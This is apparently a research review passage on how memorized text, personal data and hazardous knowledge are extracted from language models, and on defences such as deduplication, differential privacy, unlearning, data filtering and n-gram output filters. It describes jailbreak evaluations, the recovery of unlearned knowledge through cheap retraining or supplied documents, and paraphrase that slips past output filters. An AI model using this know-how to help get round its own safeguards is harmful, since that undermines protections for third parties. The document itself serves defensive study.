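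How often a detail appears in the fine-tuning data matters even more. For *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) added 800 email addresses and phone numbers to a fine-tuning dataset, repeating each between one and 50 times. After fine-tuning, they gave the models the text that came before each item. Llama 3.2 1B completed 16.4 percent of the items that appeared five times, 64.4 percent of those that appeared ten times and 94.7 percent of those that appeared 20 times. Gemma 3 1B completed almost none of the items that appeared ten times, but 61.7 percent of those that appeared 50 times. A company therefore can't rely on one safe number of repetitions for every model.

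Noor and colleagues also tested VaultGemma, which Google had trained from the start with differential privacy. It still completed 45.8 percent of the items that appeared 50 times in the fine-tuning data, because the privacy guarantee covers only the original training data.

Companies can try to remove personal details from training data before fine-tuning. Furukawa and Oprea did this with Microsoft's Presidio, a program that replaces such details with placeholders, but it missed nearly half of the locations and mistook some medication quantities for dates of birth. The model also learned to write placeholders. When a medical request required it to use personal details, only 64.3 percent of its replies were free of placeholders.

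Differential privacy during fine-tuning gave much stronger protection in tests by Noor and colleagues. The method limits the influence of each training example and then adds random noise. Limiting the influence without adding noise delayed extraction in some models but increased it in Gemma 3, from 61.7 to 83.3 percent at 50 repetitions. With the noise added, Noor and colleagues extracted no items from any of the four models, even when they sampled ten answers for each. But the models also became worse at ordinary tasks. On a standard test of whether one sentence follows from another, Llama's accuracy fell from 80.7 percent without the noise to 47.4 percent with it. VaultGemma's fell from 63.9 to 32.4 percent, about the same as random guessing among three answers. Some of the protection may therefore have come from the models learning less of everything, including the secrets.

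## Measuring extraction when the target is knowledge

Since hazardous knowledge has no original text to compare an answer with, researchers give the model an exam, grade its free-form answers, or check whether people perform better with its help. These methods measure different things, so a model can look dangerous on one and harmless on another.

### Multiple-choice tests

A widely used test is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, which Nathaniel Li and others published in 2024. It has 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry, according to *ICCU* (2026). The questions are a proxy because they cover harmless facts close to the dangerous ones, which makes them safe to publish. A program can mark the test, and it doesn't matter where the model learned the answers.

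With four options per question, random guessing scores 25 percent. But O'Brien, Casper and colleagues found in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that always picking the longest option scores 46 percent on the biology questions. Three language models could also answer 405 of the questions, or 31.81 percent, from the options alone. The researchers had trained their own comparison model only until it reached about 50 percent, only about 4 points above the longest-answer rule. They therefore dropped the 405 questions from one version of the test. In another version, the model rated each answer without seeing the others.

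A multiple-choice question can be sound even if a model can answer it from the options alone. The model may infer the question from the options, but it still needs the knowledge to answer it. *BenchMarker* (2026) therefore reports a shortcut only when models pick the right option but guess the wrong question. By that standard, some of the 405 questions may be sound.

Even a clean score measures only factual recall, not the ability to work through a long task or use tools. Tests of practical problem-solving come closer to measuring those abilities. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that in 2025 the leading model outscored 94 percent of expert virologists on one such test about virology.

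An exam of this kind also doesn't show whether a chatbot would give the answer to a user. The biosecurity organization SecureBio tests that separately with BioTIER, a set of 542 expert-written prompts in three tiers of risk. A model's results can change after its release. In SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), one Anthropic model's score for answering harmless prompts rose from about 37 to 57 percent in early November. Unlike WMDP, a refusal test records only whether the model answered, not whether the answer was any good.

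### Grading free answers

Rubric grading measures how much of a useful answer got through. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic asked testers to find a jailbreak that worked on eight hazardous questions. Language models wrote a list of criteria for each question and then checked how many of them an answer met. The same model without safeguards set the standard:

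an answer counts as harmful if criteria met ≥ ½ × criteria met by the unprotected model

If the unprotected model's answer meets 20 criteria, for example, a jailbroken answer must meet 10 to pass. The researchers classed an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if its answers passed on more than five of the eight questions.

This standard helps separate the effect of the safeguards from gaps in the model's knowledge. It is also relative, so if the unprotected model meets only six criteria, an answer that meets three counts as harmful. An answer that meets half the criteria may lack the one step that the others depend on, or it may contain the step the attacker was missing. Because the grading is based on detail, a detailed but wrong answer might also pass.

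### Whether people do better with a model's help

Uplift is the difference between what people can do with a model and what they can do without it. Uplift studies measure this by comparing people who have the model with a control group, who usually have only the internet.

Zhang and colleagues gave biology problems to 57 novices, who worked at a computer for up to 13 hours on the longest tasks. Accuracy was just over 17 percent for those with access to models from 2025 and about 5 percent for those without, so it was more than three times as high with the models. The "4.16 times more accurate" in the paper's headline is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer rather than the share of right answers.

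The novices often did worse than the models alone. On LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions, they scored 42.2 percent with the models' help, while the best model scored 60.5 percent by itself. On one long design task, the models gave them no advantage. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because everyone received the key scientific paper at the start, which would mean that much of a model's value lies in finding the right source. The evidence from that task is weak, though, because the participants' instructions were missing a section and some models refused to answer.

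A model's ability to answer questions well doesn't guarantee that its users will succeed in a laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with models or with only the internet. The novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks that stood in for work with viruses, and the models had no safety classifiers. Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 percent).

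The trial may have missed a real benefit from the models, because so few people finished that it had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The group with models got further on 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In an analysis that pooled all the tasks, success on a typical task was an estimated 1.4 times as likely with models, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A large uplift therefore looks unlikely for these models and users, but a modest one remains quite possible.

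One explanation for the low success rate was that laboratory work depends on manual skill, which a chatbot can't teach. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) read the participants' chats and notebooks and found that choosing the wrong approach was another cause. In one task, 60 people with models had requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. But many had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 ended up with an approach that could have worked, and 12 of these succeeded. The success rate at the manual stage may therefore have been as high as 41 percent (12 of 29), not 21 percent (12 of 56), although those who started with the wrong approach might have failed at the manual stage too. The models had often given bad advice, but Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models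 no longer make several of these mistakes.

In a third design, experts grade plans that nobody carries out. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, recruited 527 non-experts to write chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear plans. The experts didn't know which plans had been written or revised with Amazon's unreleased model. To count as material uplift, an improvement had to be statistically significant and cover at least 10 percent of the grading scale. It also had to appear both when people used the model from the start and when they used it to revise a plan they had already written.

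Depending on the field, 19 to 69 percent of the model-assisted work was rated expert level or better, but only the radiological field met the test for material uplift. A high rating therefore does not prove that the model helped much. After Amazon added safeguards, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds in a repeat test. The ratings are still predictions, because a plan that looks sound on paper may fail in practice.

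The choice of control group also affects the result. In a small trial, the developer of the model Beam compared it with an existing model, Kimi K3, instead of with the internet. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the result as not statistically significant. Comparing a new model with an existing one estimates how much danger the new model adds, so a model could pass simply because an equally dangerous one is already available.

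Developers have reached conclusions about risk that the public trials haven't tested. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stricter protections in 2025 because it could no longer confidently rule out that its best models would help people with a basic scientific education to develop such weapons. In August 2026 the company went further, saying in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that its tests show Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift. It judged the uplift from the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 to be limited. The large public trials used models from 2025, so they can't confirm or refute the assessment of Fable 5. An outside assessment, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, urges Anthropic to run more tests with human participants.

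### Leaks through permissible answers

Refusal tests and rubrics score one answer at a time. In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) argue that this misses an important kind of leak, in which an attacker may be able to infer a forbidden answer from several answers that a provider would have good reason to allow. This can happen because hazardous knowledge also has ordinary uses and facts build on one another. The model never produces a forbidden output, so the usual tests record no failure.

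They propose to measure what the attacker has learned by the end of all the exchanges. Let *p*₀ be the probability that the attacker gave to the correct answer beforehand, and *p*₁ the probability afterwards:

leakage = *p*₁ × log(*p*₁ / *p*₀)

The logarithm alone would be the same for a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 as for a rise from 0.001 to 0.009, since both are ninefold. Multiplying by *p*₁ gives about 1.98 in the first case and 0.02 in the second, because the second attacker still has almost no idea of the answer. If an attacker already knew the answer, the leakage is zero, because the formula, like an uplift study, measures only what the model added.

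Glukhov and colleagues tested whether an attacker could combine harmless-looking answers to answer WMDP questions that a safety filter had flagged. Two small language models acted as attackers. On the biology questions, measured leakage from permissible answers was 0.95 for one attacker and 0.59 for the other, compared with 0.43 and 0.28 for a standard jailbreak. On chemistry, the advantage was statistically clear for only one attacker. The results support the claim that harmless-looking answers can add up, but the experiment was very different from real misuse because the attackers chose from a few options, one of which was correct. The models and filter also date from 2024.

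Glukhov and colleagues prove that any defence that guarantees a limit on this kind of leakage makes the model less useful, although a provider could accept weaker protection in exchange for a more useful model. One defence in the paper returns a blank reply at random, to honest users as well as attackers. If the most revealing question would leak 0.5 and the provider allows 0.1, the model can answer only one time in five. To keep the total at 0.1 over ten independent questions, the provider must lower the limit for each to 0.01, and the model can then answer only one time in fifty.

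They compare the problem with an older one in privacy. Removing names from a dataset may not make the people in it anonymous, as organizations used to assume. Someone might be identifiable as the dentist in a certain small town who has triplets. Each fact is harmless by itself and shared by many people, but the combination may fit only one. Differential privacy, a response to this problem, doesn't depend on labelling individual facts as safe or dangerous.

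The comparison is good but not exact. Identifying a person means narrowing a fixed list of people, and every true fact shortens it. Technical facts don't combine so mechanically, and someone who has all of them may still not understand how they fit together.

Reassembling a book from short quotations is a similar problem with an easier solution. A 100,000-word novel consists of 2,000 passages of 50 words, and a provider might allow any one of them as a quotation. A program can add up how much of the book one account has received and stop at a limit. The provider could also permanently withhold some pages, as Google Books does. Neither approach works well for hazardous knowledge, which can't be measured in pages. The value of each piece also depends on what the attacker already has. To someone who has the rest of a method, one missing fact may be worth more than everything else the model could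 tell them.

### Where the analogy with recited text breaks down

When a model recites a long passage of a novel, it must have learned the passage from a copy. A correct technical answer doesn't show that the model was trained on a source containing it, because a capable model may infer what it never read. The answer may also come from the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained without the relevant biology texts could still answer questions when given a passage containing the answer. A good answer from a chatbot with web search is therefore weak evidence about what its weights contain.

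Checking the result is also harder than with a phone number or a novel, especially for novices. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, participants with access to models were right only about 45 percent of the time when they said they were 100 percent confident. Most had tried to verify the models' answers. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices in their trial may also have failed to recognize wrong answers, which would be consistent with the bad advice they followed. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) says that people with some university training may gain more from a model than complete beginners, because they ask better questions and can judge the replies. The same output may therefore be a successful extraction for one attacker but waste months of another's time. This difference is smaller in cybersecurity, where an attacker can often run a program and see whether it works.

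Getting past a model's safeguards can also make its answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of difficult science questions with four options each. The model normally answered 74.2 percent correctly. Under two attacks that had evaded an earlier set of safeguards, its accuracy fell to 32.3 and 49 percent. Guessing would give 25 percent, so the first attack removed most of the model's advantage over chance. The damage grows when a task has several steps. If a task required five correct answers in a row, each as likely as on this test, the chance of getting them all would fall from about 22 percent to 0.4 percent under the first attack and 3 percent under the second.

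A jailbreak can do much less damage to recitation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet still produced nearly all of *Harry Potter* after being jailbroken. The gap between 32.3 and 49 percent is a reason not to rely on jailbreaks doing this damage. Cunningham and colleagues take the gap as a sign that attackers can probably find less damaging methods.

### Is "extraction" the right word?

"Extraction" is arguably the right word for hazardous knowledge too, because the attacker does much the same thing as with copyrighted text and personal data. The developer has trained the model not to reveal something it could produce, and the attacker looks for a way to make it do so. A jailbreak that gets a model to reproduce a novel may therefore also get it to answer a hazardous chemistry question. The knowledge also comes at least partly from training data, since models trained without the relevant texts do worse on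 tests of it.

The argument against using the word "extraction" for hazardous knowledge is that it suggests something passes intact from the model to the attacker. The model may instead work out the answer on the spot, the attack may make that answer worse, and the attacker may be unable to use it. The attacker may not need to extract anything if a series of permissible answers is enough. On this view, "uplift" is the better word because it describes a change in what a person can do.

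When the target is knowledge, the term "extraction" describes what an attacker is trying to do better than it describes the result. If a model outputs a long passage of a novel, the attack has clearly worked, but a page of technical advice is not enough to show success. A claim to have extracted hazardous knowledge therefore means little without a judgement of whether the answer was correct and a comparison with what the same person could have found without the model.

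## Experiments on keeping content out of the model

Every attack described so far depends on the model having learned the content. Developers can try to prevent that by changing the training data or procedure, or to undo it by editing the finished weights. These defences matter most for open-weight models, which no outside filter can protect.

### Removing repeated text

Web text is full of repetition. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found a single 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times in C4, a large public training set. Models trained on such data copied over 1 percent of their unprompted output from it word for word. When the researchers removed repeated text before training, a step called deduplication, the models produced memorized text a tenth as often. The models also needed fewer training steps to reach the same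 accuracy, which gives developers a reason to deduplicate besides preventing leaks.

The effect is large because memorized output rises much faster than the number of copies. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) reports this pattern for every model in its tests, and that models very rarely regenerate text that appears only once in the training data. According to *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023), models generate a passage with ten copies about 1,000 times as often, on average, as a passage with one.

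Deduplication works less well on the most repeated text. Carlini and colleagues compared 1.5-billion-parameter models trained on C4 with and without deduplication. For passages with fewer than 35 copies in the original data, deduplication cut the share memorized from 3.6 to 1.2 percent. For passages with more than about 100 copies, it didn't help. They suspect that deduplication always misses some copies, because any method fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes of text has to use a simple definition of a duplicate. Nasr and colleagues likewise found that deduplication only slightly reduced the total amount of text they could extract from the Pythia models, which they attribute to a method that was too coarse.

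Copies with small differences are hard to catch. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) planted sets of ten similar sequences in a model's training data and measured how well a test could tell planted sequences from others, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.90 when the copies were identical and still 0.87 when four tokens were replaced in each copy. Changes of this kind can get past a program that looks for repeated runs of 50 tokens.

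A famous novel exists in many variants, because editions differ in spelling and punctuation, and reviews, study guides and fan sites quote different passages. Fame itself seems to affect memorization much less than the number of copies does. In *Hubble* (2025), Wei, Godbole and colleagues trained models of 1 and 8 billion parameters on ordinary web text into which they had inserted book passages and biographies up to 256 times each. The smaller models memorized passages from popular and unpopular books about equally well when the number of copies was the same, and the larger ones memorized passages from the popular books only slightly better.

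Widely repeated facts also survive deduplication, because each source states them in its own words. Wei and colleagues trained some models on many paraphrases of each biography instead of exact copies, and these models could still supply the personal details. At high repetition, the larger one was better at answering from a name alone than its counterpart trained on exact copies. A stalker would need that ability. For the same reason, deduplication cannot keep hazardous knowledge out of a model, since ten textbooks may explain one technique without sharing a sentence.

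The Hubble experiments suggest two other ways to reduce memorization. The first is to train on more data, which dilutes the sensitive text. With the same number of inserted copies, models trained on 500 billion tokens memorized less than models trained on 100 billion. This should help protect an address that appears on one page, but it may not help with *Harry Potter*, because a larger collection of web text will usually contain more copies of the book. The second is to put sensitive text early in training. A 1-billion-parameter model that saw the inserted text only in the first quarter of training had not memorized it by the end, while a model that saw it only in the last quarter memorized more than usual. However, a developer who knows which text is sensitive enough to put early could simply leave it out.

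### A mathematical limit on what one record can reveal

Deduplication makes memorization less likely but doesn't put a limit on it. Differential privacy does. The guarantee compares two training runs that are identical except that one includes a particular record and the other doesn't. For any outcome, such as the model giving out a certain phone number:

P(outcome with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome without the record) + δ

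The developer chooses ε (epsilon), and a smaller value gives stronger protection. The following example omits the other term, δ (delta), which is a tiny allowance for failure.

Suppose an attacker knows the area code of someone's phone number and needs the other seven digits. A model that was not trained on the number would produce it about once in ten million attempts. If ε is 8, then e^ε is about 2,981, so a model that was trained on the page with the number has at most about a 3 in 10,000 chance of producing it in one attempt. The real chance may be much lower.

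The guarantee covers one record at a time. If the number appears on ten pages, the two training runs differ by ten records and the exponent becomes ten times as large. The limit is then far above 100 percent, so it guarantees nothing. The table shows how quickly this happens.

| Pages with the number | Highest possible chance at ε = 8 | Highest possible chance at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 in 10,000 | 3 in 10 million |
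| 2 | 89 in 100 | 7 in 10 million |
| 3 | No limit | 2 in a million |
| 10 | No limit | 2 in 1,000 |

Lowering ε protects repeated records better, but it requires more random noise in training, which makes the model worse. A developer could also define a record as everything about one person. That works for a company's customer files but not for web pages, because nobody knows which pages are about the same person.

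The method can work well in practice. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports that tests for exact and approximate memorization found none in Google's model of the same name, then the largest open-weight model of its kind. It also reports that such models are still less capable than ordinary ones. Part of this loss comes from protecting all text equally, although *Provably Confidential Language Modelling* (2022) notes that most of a typical email isn't confidential. Protecting only the confidential parts would reduce capability less, but the same paper shows that an attacker can then extract any confidential text the screening program misses.

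Differential privacy suits personal data that appears in one place. It does little to protect a widely quoted novel, whose sentences appear in thousands of records. Leaving out any one record would barely change the model, so a model could satisfy the guarantee and still recite the opening chapter. Differential privacy is even less suited to keeping out scientific knowledge. It lets a model learn whatever many records have in common, since otherwise the model could learn nothing useful. If hundreds of papers describe a dangerous technique, a model can learn it without depending on any single paper, and so without violating the guarantee.

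### Two meanings of unlearning

Retraining a large model from scratch without the unwanted data is usually too expensive to do on request, so researchers have looked for ways to edit the existing weights.

Many of these methods start from gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse. Ordinary training raises the probability of each passage, and gradient ascent lowers the probability of the passages that the developer wants gone. Because this can wreck the model, developers usually combine it with ordinary training on text they want to keep:

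total loss = forgetting loss + λ × retaining loss

The weight λ sets how much the second goal counts. Other methods scramble the model's internal representation of a topic instead of targeting the probabilities. The survey *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) separates methods meant to remove knowledge from methods meant only to suppress it, and reviews evidence that many in the first group behave like suppression in practice.

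Bogen and colleagues identify five mismatches between what people want from unlearning and what it can do. Suppressing an output doesn't remove the data behind it. The output can also still appear after the data is removed, because a model that has seen other phone numbers, for example, could produce the deleted one. A model can also reason from new information in a prompt. For example, after a developer deletes one patient's records, the model might still infer that patient's health from what it learned about similar people. People can use harmless outputs for harmful purposes. Finally, unlearning tends to damage knowledge that the developer wanted to keep.

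In 2026, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues argued in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* that the word "unlearning" covers two separate goals. *Untraining* a set of examples means producing a model like one that had never trained on them. *Unlearning*, in their stricter sense, means producing a model like one that had never trained on any example of the same concept or behaviour, including examples nobody has listed. Untraining already has a formal standard, borrowed from differential privacy, which requires the edited model to be nearly statistically indistinguishable from one retrained without the examples. The definition of unlearning is still only rough, because a developer often can't specify every example of a behaviour.

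The distinction explains why a method can succeed for one kind of content and appear to fail for another. Untraining is enough to delete a phone number from a model, provided that the developer finds every page with the number. Untraining one pirated copy of *Harry Potter* would leave the model with everything it had learned from the other copies. For hazardous knowledge, untraining is the wrong goal. Even if a developer perfectly untrains 50 papers on a technique, the model may have learned it from a 51st, so finding the knowledge intact in a test would not prove that the untraining had failed.

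Current methods also have trouble removing only their targets. Wei and colleagues tried three of them on the 8-billion-parameter Hubble model, using half of the most repeated book passages and biographies as targets and checking whether the other half stayed intact. All three methods damaged the other half too, and none came close enough to matching a model never trained on the targets. Facts are also hard to remove because a model can infer one from another. For example, a model that can still identify someone's mother and her other children can infer a sibling relationship that the developer has deleted. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) tested four methods on four models and 55 target facts. No method reached 0.8 out of 1 on both removing the supporting facts and keeping the rest of the model's knowledge accurate.

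### What comes back after retraining

A model that refuses to answer may have lost the knowledge or only suppressed it. Retraining can help tell the two apart, since a model should recover suppressed knowledge faster than it learns something new. As in fine-tuning extraction, though, the retraining data must not contain the answers.

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) designed a test that meets this condition. They retrained models on some of the facts that unlearning was supposed to remove, then asked about other removed facts that no one could guess from the first group. The models recovered 88 percent of their original accuracy. New learning can't explain this, so most of the information must have remained in the weights.

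Tests with proxy questions about hazardous knowledge gave similar results. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports full recovery after retraining on a small number of removed or related examples, and retraining on biology also brought back knowledge of cybersecurity. Retraining on irrelevant text did not work in those experiments, but in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024), Doshi and Stickland restored almost all of the original performance with unrelated data. The two studies used different unlearning methods, which may explain the disagreement. Doshi and Stickland also found that an attacker may not need to retrain the model, because rewording the questions or putting five worked examples in the prompt could raise accuracy more than tenfold.

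The strongest evidence that unlearning can withstand retraining comes from *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), which presents a newer method. After unlearning facts on five topics, the researchers retrained the model on two of them and tested it on the other three. It answered 3 of 60 questions correctly after 200 steps of retraining and 9 of 60 after 1,000. An older method designed to resist such retraining did much worse in a related test, where the model's score on the removed facts rose to 58 percent. The newer result is encouraging, but the test used few questions, and the researchers assumed that the attacker did not have the removed data.

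Two experiments provide limited evidence that attackers can recover personal data after unlearning, because both retrained the model on the text that researchers had tried to remove. An attacker who had that text would already have the information. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) reports that a secret planted in a model and then suppressed returned within one to three steps of retraining. *BLADE* (2026) introduces an unlearning method that outperformed seven others on invented biographies, but one pass of retraining on those biographies undermined it. The attack on Enron email addresses described earlier did not require the target text, and it gained almost nothing against models that had undergone explicit unlearning. But tests on invented biographies may overstate how well unlearning works, because researchers add the biographies to a finished model by fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger found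 signs that information learned this way is easier to remove than information from the original training.

The clearest evidence that suppressed book text can be recovered comes from aligned models that had stopped reciting it. Fine-tuning them on one novelist's work restored long passages by other authors, so an attacker can recover text without supplying it. An unlearning method that targeted a particular novel might resist such fine-tuning better or worse than alignment did.

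### Filtering the training data

The alternative is to keep the content out from the start. O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained some on unfiltered data and others on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats.

The filter had two stages. A program first checked each document for terms from a list that a language model had compiled from relevant papers. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, over 90 percent of the total, went straight into the training data. A small classifier then selected which of the rest to discard. Because so few documents reached the classifier, running it took only 0.83 percent as much computation as training the model. In a stricter version, the researchers skipped the classifier and discarded every document with two or more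 of the terms. This removed about 8 percent of the main training set, including some harmless biology.

The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on proxy questions about biological threats. When they had to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives, they did no better than chance. Filtering did not measurably harm their general knowledge. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, though, filtering was less effective than circuit breaking, a form of further training that disrupts a finished model's internal processing of harmful text.

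Retraining reversed that ranking. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps, and circuit breaking failed quickly even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text. The same text had no effect on the filtered models, which also resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of the kind of biology text the filter had removed. One would expect this if the filtered models had to learn the knowledge, while the others only had to recover it.

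O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms, since someone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They think good data would be harder to obtain than computing power. The public collection of proxy documents and questions they used cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material might be harder to assemble.

A more serious weakness was that the filtered models could still answer questions from documents in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, and the two defences together performed best overall. But every defence in the study failed when the researchers both retrained the model and gave it documents.

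The results may not transfer directly to leading models, given the weak comparison model and the limits of the proxy questions. Filtering also seems to work for knowledge but not for behaviour, since models trained on data without toxic language can still produce it. This may be because producing toxic language doesn't require precise information, as virology does.

### Finer filters and larger models

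Discarding whole documents loses useful text when only a sentence is unwanted, and it misses scattered fragments. GPT-2, for example, learned some French from occasional phrases in the English web pages OpenAI trained it on. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. They tried to remove medicine, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, while preserving biology. In the most effective version, they replaced each medical token with a blank marker and didn't train the model to predict it.

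The researchers measured the effect of filtering by estimating how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as badly as the filtered one. For their largest token-filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, it was less than one seven-thousandth of the computation used to train the filtered model. When they filtered whole documents instead, it was about one-thirtieth. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on two medical exams and lost a little knowledge of biology, but the researchers detected no loss in other subjects. It was also easier to train to refuse medical questions, perhaps because a model can readily distinguish subjects that were missing from its training data from those that were included.

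Filtering was again harder to reverse than unlearning. Restoring normal performance on medical text took 13 times as much retraining data for the token-filtered model as for a model treated with a leading unlearning method. For the document-filtered model, it took only 1.5 times as much as for the unlearned model.

In October 2026, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues reported less reassuring results in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained models that predict parts of protein sequences, with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on data with and without viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at tasks involving viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins mostly unchanged. The gap grew with model size. But retraining on the missing proteins restored the lost performance for no more than about $80 in computing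 time, even for the largest model. The low cost matters because developers of open biological models already rely on this kind of filtering.

Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 in computing time, because a full retraining run takes only about ten hours on one modern processor. This assumes that the attacker has suitable data and the skill to use it. They treat the 10,000 steps as roughly the retraining needed to undo the safeguard, while O'Brien and colleagues present the same figure as a measure of its resistance. Both descriptions are fair, because the safeguard lasted far longer than earlier ones but was still cheap to attack. The protection depends mainly on how hard the removed material is to obtain, which varies by subject.

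The availability of the removed material matters much less for the other two kinds of content. An attacker who had the text of a novel or the page with a phone number would have no reason to train a model on it. Filtering can therefore protect both very well if it finds every copy. A model that was not trained on a novel has almost no chance of reproducing a long passage from it, and a model that was not trained on a phone number can only guess it. Finding every copy is difficult, however. A publisher can provide the text of a novel for comparison, and a token-level filter could in principle cut the quotations out of a review and keep the rest. There is no such reference text for personal details, and programs that scrub them can miss many, as Presidio did.

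A model may still learn to imitate a work's characters after exact copies of the work are removed from its training data. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on openly licensed pictures. When asked for Mickey Mouse, it produced a recognizable version, apparently learned from people's holiday photographs.

### Putting removed knowledge back

*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) argues that even perfect removal can be undone, because language models can use information that appears only in the prompt, so a user can supply what the developer took out. In the paper's example, a developer completely removes the concept of tigers from a model that must not reason about them, but the model retains the concepts "cat", "big" and "striped". A user can then reintroduce the tiger by describing a big, striped cat. The developer could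 prevent this by removing the concept of stripes as well, but then the model could no longer reason properly about zebras.

The argument also applies to a model that has never seen the word "tiger", so neither better unlearning nor better filtering can address it. In *Deep Ignorance*, filtered models succeeded when they were supplied with passages, which supports the argument.

How much this matters depends on what the attacker gains. Someone who pastes a chapter of a novel or a phone number into a chatbot and gets it back has gained nothing. Technical material is different because a person can have a document without understanding it. Bogen and colleagues describe a user who already has instructions for making a toxic substance and needs a model only to explain the difficult parts.

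O'Brien and colleagues object that a person who can find the right document could often read it without a model's help. This gets weak support from the design task for which Zhang and colleagues gave every novice the key paper. The objection is stronger for simple facts than for material that requires expert interpretation. It also weakens as models get better at explaining and combining what they read.

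Shumailov and colleagues explicitly exclude privacy from their argument, which is right for a phone number but not for inferences about people. In the example of the patient's health, the user supplies ordinary details such as age and address, and the model draws a sensitive conclusion that the user didn't have.

Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter a model's inputs and outputs, because a prompt can reintroduce removed knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a model's ability to use supplied documents could also help a company that keeps its weights private. The company could train a model without hazardous knowledge and let it consult a restricted database only when working for trusted researchers.

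## Tests of filters that match text

A filter can stop protected content in a model's weights from reaching the user. The simplest filters compare the model's output with a stored list of protected text. They can check an answer once it is finished, discard it if it matches and have the model generate another. But a model that has thoroughly memorized a passage may produce it every time, leaving the user with no answer.

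Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models*, avoided this problem with MemFree decoding, which checks each token before the model writes it. They built it to study a kind of protection that GitHub had recently added to Copilot, its programming assistant. GitHub had not published exactly how that protection worked.

### Checking one token at a time

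A program first cuts the protected text into overlapping runs of *n* tokens and stores them. It then repeats these steps for every token of an answer:

1. The model proposes the next token.
2. The program looks up the run formed by that token and the *n* − 1 tokens before it.
3. If the run is on the list, the program sets the token's probability to zero. The model picks another token, which goes through the same check.
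4. If the run isn't on the list, the program adds the token to the answer.

Suppose the protected text is the sentence "The lighthouse keeper counted seven ships before breakfast". Each word is one token, and *n* is four. The list holds five runs, from "The lighthouse keeper counted" to "seven ships before breakfast". A user gives the model the first three words.

| Word the model proposes | Run the program looks up | On the list? | Word in the answer |
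|---|---|---|---|
| counted | The lighthouse keeper counted | Yes | tallied |
| seven | lighthouse keeper tallied seven | No | seven |
| ships | keeper tallied seven ships | No | ships |
| before | tallied seven ships before | No | before |
| breakfast | seven ships before breakfast | Yes | dawn |

The result is "The lighthouse keeper tallied seven ships before dawn". It contains none of the stored runs, but anyone who knew the original would recognize it.

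### How a Bloom filter stores the list

Searching hundreds of gigabytes of text before every token would take too long, so MemFree keeps its list in a Bloom filter, a long row of bits that all start at 0. To store a run, the program uses several hash functions, each of which converts the run into a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To look up a run, it calculates the positions again and checks the bits there. The run is probably on the list if all of them are 1, and definitely isn't if any is 0.

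The filter never misses a stored run, because nothing sets a bit back to 0. But it sometimes blocks an innocent run, when other runs happen to have set all the same bits. A longer row makes this rarer. For a false-positive rate *f*, the space needed is:

bits per stored run = −ln *f* / (ln 2)²

Ippolito and colleagues accepted a false-positive rate of about 1 percent, which requires 9.6 bits per stored run of text, whatever its length. At one lookup per token, the filter would wrongly block about five tokens in a 500-token answer. This usually does little harm, since the model can choose another word.

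For the Pile, a public training set of about 800 gigabytes, a filter holding every 10-token sequence would have taken 40.5 gigabytes. Storing only repeated sequences, which models are more likely to memorize, reduced this to 1.6 gigabytes. Ten thousand lookups took about 50 milliseconds on one processor core.

### How long a run to block

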